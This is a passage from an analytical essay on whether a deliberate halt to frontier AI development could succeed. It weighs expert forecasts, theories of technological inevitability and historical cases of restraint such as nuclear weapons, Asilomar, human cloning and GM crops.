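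A forecast that assumes no halt can't be evidence that a halt would fail. If a doctor says that an infection kills 60 percent of untreated patients, she hasn't said how well antibiotics work. The same applies to modellers who project trends in compute and algorithms and assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows. Their results correspond to Anna's 97.8 percent and don't constrain her 20 percent chance of AGI under restraint.

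The Forecasting Research Institute's 80 percent is more informative here, because the question has no clause excluding government action. A panelist who expected a permanent worldwide ban would have to lower her answer. The median expert therefore leaves at most a 20 percent chance of a halt that lasts until 2100, and that 20 percent also has to cover the possibility that AGI is too hard to build, or too expensive to meet the definition, or that the panel can't agree it has arrived. So the typical expert on this panel thinks a halt of that length is unlikely. This is a judgement about politics, on which AI scientists have no special authority, though the superforecasters gave the same figure. We can also infer little from it about shorter halts, since a fifteen-year pause beginning in 2030 would still leave more than half a century for AGI to arrive before the deadline.

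The median date of 2050 is subject to a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100, so it excludes every future in which a halt lasts for the rest of the century. People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the one in five chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI at 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so their 50 percent date would fall between those years.

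The institute also asked panelists to predict whether progress by the end of 2030 would best match a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it. If that's right, panelists who expected governments to halt training in 2028 and panelists who expected the technology to stall by itself would both have to choose "slow" as the nearest match, and readers of the results couldn't distinguish the two groups.

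### Slowing down without a decision

AI progress could slow even if nobody tried to slow it, most simply because training could become too expensive. If the cost of training the best model doubled every year, it would rise from $1 billion to about $1 trillion in ten years. No company could keep that up for long unless its revenue grew at a similar rate. Investors can also lose confidence well before costs become unsustainable, and builders of data centres depend on investors to commit money years in advance.

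Electricity and chips are physical limits. A data centre needs a grid connection, land and water as well as processors, and builders can't speed up a power station or a chip factory just by offering more for it. Much of the world's most advanced chip production is in Taiwan, so a war there could set every frontier company back at once. (AI Impacts' respondents would presumably have called that a disruption.)

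Companies have already begun building what they need for the next few years, which is evidence against an imminent shortage. In NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), Praveen Agrawal, who heads the Indian arm of the bank OakNorth, argued that capacity under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. He saw more risk for projects planned after that, when higher costs and slower approvals could lengthen the time between models. Agrawal uses AI in his business and has no inside view of a frontier laboratory, but his forecast relies on construction schedules, which are easier to predict than scientific discoveries.

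Approvals also show that an unplanned limit can be hard to distinguish from a chosen one. President Trump signed an executive order to ease federal permitting for data centres, while a bill introduced by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in June 2026 would pause their construction until Congress passes safeguards. The bill hasn't become law. If data centres run short of power in 2029, the cause could be a lack of turbines or a lack of permits, which governments decide whether to grant.

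The remaining possibility is that present methods stop working. In the Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, 52.4 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 percent were confident that current methods are enough. But about two-thirds said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. On those figures, at least 19 of the researchers who said a breakthrough is needed must also have given this answer, so they evidently think the breakthrough will come soon or has already come.

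AI progress has so far shown little sign of stalling. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

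The median expert nevertheless gave only an even chance that AI could do eight-hour tasks by 2030. Getting from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so if that took until 2030, the record would be doubling only about every three years. Many panelists probably answered before seeing the Mythos result and might since have changed their minds. If they haven't, they expect something to slow progress sharply. However, METR's measure covers only software, and a trend can continue right up until the money or the ideas run out.

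Forecasters have also misjudged slowdowns before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates that individual forecasters have published for AGI. During 2025, everyone who changed their estimate moved it later, except Benjamin Todd. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their estimate moved it earlier. The forecasts seem to follow the news of the past few months quite closely, which is a reason not to put much weight on the latest ones.

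An unplanned slowdown would be good news for someone who wants more time, but, like Ben's 10 percent, it has little bearing on whether a deliberate slowdown would work.

### Forecasts of a pause

People sometimes forecast restraint itself. On 10 October 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The article said such a scenario had been "considered fringe just months ago". The bet covered only one company and three weeks. A trader could have thought Anthropic was quite likely to pause but a treaty between the United States and China was almost impossible, and could have expected the pause to have no effect on when AGI arrives.

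Share prices are a more indirect sign of what investors expect from politics. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November, shares in the chip makers Nvidia and AMD fell 9.3 percent and 17.3 percent respectively in a day. NDTV attributed the falls to fear of closer scrutiny of data centres and slower expansion. Share prices reflect expected profits, so a law could lower AMD's share price without delaying AGI. Still, investors who thought AI would advance at the same pace under any government would have had less reason to sell.

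None of the forecasts above includes the pair of numbers that Anna gave, one for AGI with restraint and one without. Researchers could ask forecasters for the chance that the major powers ban larger training runs by 2030, and for the chance of AGI by 2040 with and without such a ban. A prediction market could similarly take bets on AGI under a ban and refund them if no ban follows. But the prices would describe futures in which governments had chosen a ban, not the effect of imposing one now. The bets would also take many years to pay out, and bettors would have no past ban on frontier AI to learn from. Forecasters would have to start from attempts to stop other technologies.

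## Do technologies arrive whatever people choose?

According to some theories of technology, any attempt to stop a useful technology will eventually fail. If one of these theories is right, past bans are evidence only of how long a future ban might last.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flying or curing an infection, rather than particular machines. If funders neglect one route to a capability, Bostrom expects people to reach it by another, or to return to the neglected route once general progress has made it so easy that it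 takes only a tiny effort. Matching human intelligence would presumably count as an important basic capability, and human brains show that it is physically possible.

Bostrom's conjecture applies only if people continue doing research, so he accepts that the outcome depends on a choice, although hardly anyone wants to end all research. If frontier AI development were halted, research in chip design, neuroscience and mathematics would continue. That condition would therefore still be met, and the conjecture would imply that somebody eventually obtains AGI.

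Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be so hard to develop that no amount of effort would reach it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A successful permanent ban on AGI would be an example. We therefore can't use the conjecture to show that such a ban would fail, because we would need to know that before we could accept the conjecture.

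His point about tiny efforts is more of a problem for a ban. If he is right, the yearly chance of AGI would rise as the rest of science advanced, and a rising yearly chance makes an event certain in the long run. But this holds only if nobody prevents the tiny effort, and whether anyone could depends on how small and how visible it is.

The conjecture also doesn't specify when technologies will arrive. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time, or inventions might come slowly with no revolution. He adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026), a blog post arguing that superintelligence is not inevitable, criticises the reasoning that because something will happen eventually, we might as well do it now. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since I will die some day,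 I may as well die today.

### When several people invent the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923), Ogburn argued that the rate of invention depends largely on how many inventions a society already has. The more it has, the faster it adds new ones, much as savings grow with compound interest. Once railways and electric motors both exist, for example, several people will think of combining them.

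The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Convergence* (2010), makes the fullest case that inventions are inevitable because different people often arrive at them independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents on the same day in 1876, and historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that even discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others, because scientists drop a problem when someone else publishes the answer. Kelly cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 62 percent of whom believed that someone had anticipated their work at least once.

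All this is good evidence about what one inventor's absence would change. If Bell had given up, people would have had telephones at about the same time. A biographer whom Kelly quotes says that without Einstein, somebody else would have come up with relativity, though not for at least ten years. Ten years is short in the history of physics, but it is twenty times as long as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for in 2023.

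Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone stopped. Bell and Gray both lived in a country that let them experiment, granted patents for the results and allowed companies to string up wires. They invented the telephone at the same time partly because they shared these conditions, so we can't infer from the coincidence whether anyone would have invented it under different conditions.

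A list of successes also leaves out the inventions that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton, whose work Kelly reports, combined several lists into 1,546 cases and compared the number with two discoverers, three discoverers and so on. The numbers fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen when each is independent of the others. Kelly infers that inventors are largely interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also gives a figure for discoveries with no discoverer at all. If each possible discovery has an average of *μ* independent discoverers in some period, the proportion with exactly *k* of them is:

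P(*k*) = *μ*^*k* e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

Suppose each possible discovery has an average of one discoverer. Then 26 percent of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37 percent have one, and 37 percent have none. A historian would find hundreds of multiple discoveries and no trace of the ones that everybody missed. If the average rises to three, the proportion missed falls to 5 percent. Some of the missed discoveries may only be delayed, because someone may make them later. The average depends on how many people are looking and what their governments let them do, and a ban would be meant to change both.

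Kelly also compared the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions arose independently in three regions that had little contact with one another: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. The order was nearly the same in each, with a correlation of 0.93. That is striking, even if some of the similarity is unavoidable because people need blades before they can make axes. But the list included only inventions that had arisen in all three regions. Just 22 of them also arose in the Americas, so people there either did without the other 31 or left no evidence of having them.

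Kelly accepts that the details of an invention aren't inevitable, and his own best example shows how much can depend on them. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries, working in secret from each other, worked out the formula for the critical mass in a nuclear chain reaction. Only two of the teams used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of an invention, but only about one in ten gets through each later stage, from working out a method to building a reliable device. Training a frontier model is one of the later, more expensive stages, and very few of the thousands of people who understand roughly how to do it can pay for it.

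### How competition narrows choice

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version in 1967. He thought that inventions come in a fairly fixed order, because each needs the knowledge and materials that earlier ones provide, and that machines change history by changing people's material conditions. But he regarded determinism as a problem specific to a period when capitalism had unleashed technical change and societies had barely begun to build institutions to control it.

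Later historians and sociologists mostly rejected determinism. They studied inventions closely and found people arguing over rival designs, following dead ends and making choices. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) observes that scholars still favour this approach, while politicians and engineers talk about AI as a force acting on society from outside. Its main example is the US senator Bernie Sanders, who wants strong laws to protect workers but says everybody agrees that AI will transform the country.

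Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism as an academic before joining Google DeepMind, thinks the critics dismissed too much. In 2015 he sorted the claims people call determinist into several types, some of which he discussed in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. "Technological politics" is the idea that people pursue political aims through design. For example, the planners of Paris built straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. "Technological momentum" is the tendency of a system to persist once people have sunk money into it, as Americans did by building cities around the car. Neither would make AGI inevitable, since the planners chose to build the boulevards and momentum builds only after people have chosen to invest in a system.

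Dafoe's own mechanism comes closer. Suppose a new technology makes its users richer or stronger. Societies can ignore it and be no worse off until one adopts it and gains an advantage over its neighbours in trade or war. The neighbours must then adopt it too or lose resources to that society. After enough rounds, nearly every surviving society uses the technology, including some that would have preferred a world without it. Most societies foresee the risk of defeat and act before it happens, so the pressure continues in peacetime. Dafoe accepts the old saying that technology only opens a door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

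His main example is Japan. On his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without modern weapons for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Japan got a new government in the upheaval that followed, and that government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

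Perry could force Japan to abandon its choice only because the Western powers hadn't also given up steamships and cannon. Competition explains why one country can't give up a technology for ever while its rivals keep developing it, but it gives much less reason to think that all the countries able to build the technology couldn't give it up together. Such an agreement might still fail if a member cheated or an outsider caught up. Japan also kept to its choice alone for two centuries, though Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected it from invasion. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no such barrier.

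Competition also favours only those technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them. Borretti argues that superintelligence would not strengthen its makers, because they would lose control of it. If that's true, a society gains nothing by building it first. Competition could still drive societies towards it, though, because each earlier improvement might bring wealth and military power, and a government that expected to stay in control would have reason to continue even if it was wrong.

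Governments can also be wrong about their rivals. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that new research might lead to atomic bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, although, as Technology and Society notes, Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. Much of the pressure Dafoe describes came, in this case, from what Americans believed about Germany, so better information about a rival could weaken such pressure.

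Dafoe thinks that scholars who see choice everywhere and scholars who see determinism are often working at different scales. Someone who studies one design team for a year finds decisions that could have gone another way, while someone who studies a thousand years of history finds that societies with more powerful technology have spread, and both can be right. His mechanism may well help us predict where AI will be in several centuries, but a proposal to halt it concerns a few companies and governments over a few years, and he thinks individual decisions can matter a great deal at that scale. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because he believes that much depends, at pivotal moments, on the character and ideas of the people present.

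### Paths not taken

Historians who stress choice often appeal to path dependence, the lasting effect of early and sometimes accidental events on which technologies people end up with. Matt Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that path dependence is probably strong. New technologies often combine old ones, and even a hundred components can be combined in groups of five in about 75 million ways. Inventors have tried only a small, haphazard selection of what is possible. When one option gets an early lead, perhaps by luck, it attracts more money and expertise, which improves it further and makes the alternatives look worse than they might have been.

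In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Xiaochang Li argues that the rise of machine learning from large amounts of data was "neither natural nor inevitable". Until the 1970s, most researchers in speech recognition tried to give computers explicit knowledge of language. A group at IBM instead used statistics to predict the most likely sequence of words. They had more computing power than anyone else and about 100 million words of digital text, at a time when such text was very scarce. Much of it came from the US government's antitrust suit against IBM, for which the company had employed a warehouse full of typists to record the testimony on punched cards. The group's success led researchers in other fields to switch to data-driven methods.

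Without the lawsuit, the change might have come years later, but it probably still would have come, because digital text and computing power both became cheap and somebody else would have tried the same thing. Dafoe makes this argument about neural networks. Researchers had the central ideas long before they had enough computing power to make them useful, and once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could have stumbled on what others had missed. He thinks many claims of path dependence are "probably overstated", because a technology's costs and benefits often matter more than people's early choices about where to invest.

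Clancy also sees limits to path dependence. Most of the possible combinations may be useless, people can look ahead, unlike biological evolution, and inventors can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. He expects policy to greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major kinds will appear eventually. Path dependence supports the case for a halt less than critics of inevitability sometimes suppose. It gives some hope of delaying AGI or building a different kind of AI first, but little assurance that nobody will ever build AGI.

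Forecasts about other technologies can take political choices for granted too. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* quotes a 2012 prediction that half of American colleges would disappear within fifty years because of technology that "nothing can stop". It replies that such trends also depend on economic policy, law, political power and changing values. Dafoe would probably agree, but he warns against making campaigners naive about what they can change. If competition fully offsets their efforts, they would do better to work on changing the competition itself.

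### How many people would have to stop?

A simpler argument for inevitability is that if many groups are trying to build something, it will exist unless all of them fail or stop. Suppose twenty companies each have a 10 percent chance of building AGI by some date. If their chances are independent, the probability that they all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, which leaves an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Persuading one company to stop would only lower this to 86 percent.

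The result depends on how many companies there are and how independent their chances are. With only two companies, each with the same 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 19 percent. Now suppose that all twenty use the same method, which has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, each company has an independent 20 percent chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each company's overall chance is still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 49 percent.

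| Who is trying | Chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 independent companies | 10% | 19% |
| 5 independent companies | 10% | 41% |
| 20 independent companies | 10% | 88% |
| 20 companies sharing a method that may not work | 10% | 49% |
| 200 independent groups | 1% | 87% |

Borretti doubts that frontier AI is inevitable, mainly because it has few developers and they don't work independently. In effect, two frontier companies in the same city are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get slightly further. The same small group of researchers moves between the leading developers, which have all adopted the same methods at about the same time. Only the United States and China are in the race. Borretti also notes that the spread of nuclear weapons once looked harder to stop, when countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them.

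This is a strong reply to the claim that too many people are involved for anyone to stop them. Two governments could stop most of the work, and if both did, all the companies' chances would fall at once, though this doesn't show that the governments would want to. Borretti's claim that the companies have too little political power to resist regulation is less convincing, because a government that wants to win a race may protect them anyway.

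Counting only the leaders also understates how many groups a lasting halt would have to cover. A company two years behind the frontier hardly matters today, but it could catch up in two years if the leaders stopped and it carried on. When researchers move between companies, the companies become more alike, which lowers the chance that one succeeds where the others fail. But if only one company stopped, its researchers could join a rival and make that rival more likely to succeed.

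Falling costs would weaken Borretti's argument over time. Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability would cost $100 billion today, and the cost halves every year. After ten years it would be about $100 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. After twenty it would be less than $100,000. Hundreds of groups could then try, in many countries and with different methods, and even if each had only a 1 percent chance, one would probably succeed. Dafoe's point about doctoral students would then apply to AGI itself.

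But costs may not fall that fast during a halt, because some of the savings come from the frontier companies' own research and from a chip industry that depends on their orders. If the cost fell by a tenth each year instead of by half, it would still be about $35 billion after ten years and $12 billion after twenty, and only a few companies and governments could pay. A halt that covered only large training runs would still let others publish better methods and make cheaper chips, so costs might fall more slowly but still by much more than a tenth each year.

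## Have valuable technologies been held back before?

None of these theories settles how long people can go without a technology they could build if they tried. People have often held back from building such technologies, and several researchers interested in slowing AI have collected examples.

### Collecting the cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 possible cases of technological restraint. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. His list includes technologies that people delayed, never built, or built and then abandoned, whether they did so alone, by agreement, or because outsiders forced them to. He also rated each case for its relevance to AGI and the strength of the restraint, but he calls the ratings subjective and says many of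 the cases need much more study.

The flying shuttle was not invented until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. These examples count against Mechanize's claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. But oversights and lost budget fights are weak evidence of whether governments could ban something that powerful people want.

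Maas thinks more technologies have been held back than anyone has recorded. In Verfassungsblog, he argues that failures of arms control are easy to remember, while technologies that were never built are mostly forgotten. When a state gives up a technology because of the risk, people may later assume that it would never have worked. This is plausible, but there may also be a bias in the other direction. Someone looking for examples of restraint will find them, and an abandoned project can look more promising than it was because nobody ever saw it fail. To work out how often restraint succeeds, we would also need a list of the technologies that people tried to stop and couldn't.

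In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace observes that countries with quite different cultures often arrived at similar restrictions without negotiating them.

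She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin is a good example of how long people can neglect a valuable idea, but it doesn't show that progress stays slow once they pursue it, since factories were mass-producing the drug within about five years of that first serious effort.

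Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. This rules out the sawmills and the flying shuttle. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many possible cases but only three that the project has investigated: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

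Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most climate scientists oppose research into it, which makes funding hard to find, and campaigners have stopped individual experiments. In 2021, for example, a Harvard team planned a flight over northern Sweden to test its equipment without releasing any particles. The university's advisory committee put the flight on hold within weeks of a protest by the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups.

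Scientific opinion can also weaken a taboo. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports that the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published an article on it in 2006.

In the vaccine case, ethics boards had a lot of influence and little incentive to take risks. Korzekwa points out that people blame a regulator who approves something harmful but rarely one who fails to approve something good. Researchers didn't run a trial that deliberately infected volunteers with Covid until several vaccines had been approved by the usual route. Korzekwa thinks earlier trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

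Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value. A company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, and a vaccine maker wouldn't have earned much more by selling its doses a month earlier. AI companies can charge their users directly, so they probably have a much stronger incentive to create a trillion dollars of benefit than anyone has to prevent a trillion dollars of damage from warming.

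### Nuclear weapons

Sweden's supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons in 1954. Most Swedes and leading members of the governing Social Democratic party then favoured having them. According to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on protest and technology, Sweden had the necessary capability by the late 1950s but formally abandoned the programme in 1968. A small arsenal would have deterred little and might have drawn the country into a war. It would also have competed with the welfare state for money, and public opinion had turned so strongly against the weapons that going ahead would have split the Social Democrats. The essay estimates that protest raised the chance of this outcome by only 1 to 15 percentage points. Its author has taken part in AI protests and spent just two to four hours on each case, so the figure is little more than a guess.

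No Swedish government has revived the programme, and most other countries that considered building a bomb also ended up without one. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them, so roughly 70 percent of the programmes ended without a bomb. That proportion is surprisingly high for such a powerful weapon, but it took only one successful programme to bring nuclear weapons into the world.

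The countries that held back were also mostly followers. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States had promised to defend them with its own. A halt to frontier AI would require the leaders to stop, and the leading nuclear powers have a much worse record of restraint.

In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Governments later settled for limiting the number of nuclear states through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and its inspections.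 Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Some people see the treaty and its inspections as a model for AI.

American scientists also tried to hold back the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight members present opposed a crash programme to build one. Six hoped that the United States would set an example by refraining. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb, and noted that outsiders could probably detect a test. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, reportedly after asking whether the Russians could build such a bomb and hearing that they could. The United States tested its first hydrogen device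 in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

Restraint on the hydrogen bomb was easier in 1949 because nobody had a design that would clearly work. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one, and Oppenheimer later testified that it was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". A halt to AI development might similarly lose support among researchers if someone discovered a much better method during the halt.

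We don't know whether the pledge would have worked, because Truman never offered it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. On the other hand, neither side would have had much confidence in an untested design, and each would probably have noticed if the other had run a test.

### Biological weapons

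President Nixon ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons in 1969. The United States gave up little because it already had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers didn't want to encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975 without any system of inspection.

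The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Korzekwa warns that governments will do things widely considered unethical if they expect to keep them secret, and gives this programme as the best example he can think of.

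Most members of the convention have no known programme, so it may well have discouraged many countries from starting one. But it failed to restrain one of the two countries that mattered most, and an AI treaty that relied on promises alone could fail in the same way.

### Experiments that scientists postponed

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. Researchers appear to have complied. The full pause lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, where about 140 participants agreed to replace it with safety rules but continued to prohibit the most dangerous experiments. Regulators relaxed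 the rules as the fears faded, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

Asilomar is an encouraging example for anyone who wants a pause, because the scientists stopped, agreed on precautions and then resumed their work. But the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974. Most of the researchers depended on public funders, who could enforce the rules by withholding grants, and no one lost large sums by waiting until February 1975. Korzekwa thinks scientists have particularly strong influence over a technology in its early stages. He doubts that they could make AI research taboo now that so many people have built careers on it.

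Biologists are trying to hold back mirror life before anyone can make it. Proteins and DNA could in principle exist in a mirror-image form, as a left-hand glove mirrors a right-hand one, and a bacterium built entirely from such molecules might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science* and asked researchers and funders not to pursue mirror bacteria, which they thought were probably at least a decade away. Some of them had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Researchers lose little by giving up this work, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living cell. The two years of restraint so far are weak evidence that it will last, since nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, but it helps that no company has built a business on them.

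### Cloned and edited babies

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, some technologists assumed that cloned people would follow. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine spent the next five years arguing that human cloning was the future and that everyone should get used to it. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote there that "Fear of clones is just another form of racism." Nearly thirty years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person.

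Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Restraint has therefore depended heavily on the disapproval of doctors, scientists and the public. The technique was also unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), so anyone trying it on people would probably have caused many miscarriages and perhaps harmed children. Demand was low too, because infertile couples had other ways to have a child.

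Scientists had a similar understanding about editing the genes of embryos that would become babies, but it lasted only until November 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Grace uses the case to show how little countries have pursued human genetic engineering, even though it could make them more competitive. The punishment suggests that China wasn't trying to gain an advantage over more cautious countries. But he was punished only after the twins had been born, which would be too late if the danger came from the first use of a technology rather than from many people copying it.

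### Products that the public refused

Genetically modified crops were more profitable than cloning. *Go Mobilize*, a study of the protests against the crops, quotes an account that Wall Street was "abuzz" with the possibilities of recombinant DNA in the early 1990s. Yet European opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, and by 1999 governments had stopped approving new ones. *Efficacy of AI Activism* reports that the industry spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. Europe still grows only about 0.05 percent of the world's genetically modified crops.

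Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops shows that rich companies don't always get their way. But it didn't stop the technology elsewhere. American farmers plant more than 70 million hectares of these crops, and companies have continued to develop new ones. Similarly, if Europe alone gave up frontier AI, it would have little effect on when somebody built AGI.

The US government had spent over a billion dollars on the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, when the Senate cut off funding in 1971. More than thirty environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against the aircraft, but costs were rising fast and Boeing had serious technical problems, so the protests may not have made much difference. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 but never earned back what the two governments had spent developing it. The US lost little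 by cancelling its aircraft, so this is a weak example of a country giving up a valuable technology.

### How AI compares

The table compares the cases with frontier AI, based on how things looked when people were deciding whether to go ahead. The entries are rough, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Visibility | Who could build it | Clarity of harm | Substitutes |
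|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear weapons | None | High | Fairly high | Sweden and a few other states | Very clear | Conventional forces |
| Hydrogen bomb | None | Very high | High once tested | Two states | Very clear | Large atomic bombs |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Low | Dozens of states | Clear | Nuclear weapons, for some |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High but distant | Low | Low | Many laboratories | Speculative | Few |
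| Human cloning | Low | Very low | Low | Many laboratories | Fairly clear | Fertility treatment |
| Modified crops in Europe | High | None | High | A few large companies | Disputed | Ordinary crops |
| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Low | Very high | A few states and companies | Clear for noise | Ordinary jets |
| Solar geoengineering | Low for any one company | Low | High at full scale | Many states | Disputed | Cutting emissions |
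| Mirror bacteria | Low | Uncertain | Low | Nobody yet | Theoretical but severe | Chemical synthesis |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High for data centres, low for what they run | A few companies in two states | Disputed | Existing models |

Frontier AI is the only technology in the table with both high expected profit and high military value. Swedish generals wanted a bomb, but no Swedish company expected large profits from it. Monsanto wanted to sell its seeds, but they had no military use. A government that restrains AI has to disappoint both its companies and its armed forces.

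Maas thinks it was easier for a single party to hold back a technology that took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, that one institution controlled, or that the public disliked. He thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI, which earns money at every stage of its development.

AI development is only partly visible. Korzekwa notes that inspectors would soon recognise a nuclear power station under construction but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. The small number of leading developers makes AI easier to restrict, since a government can regulate five companies more easily than five hundred laboratories.

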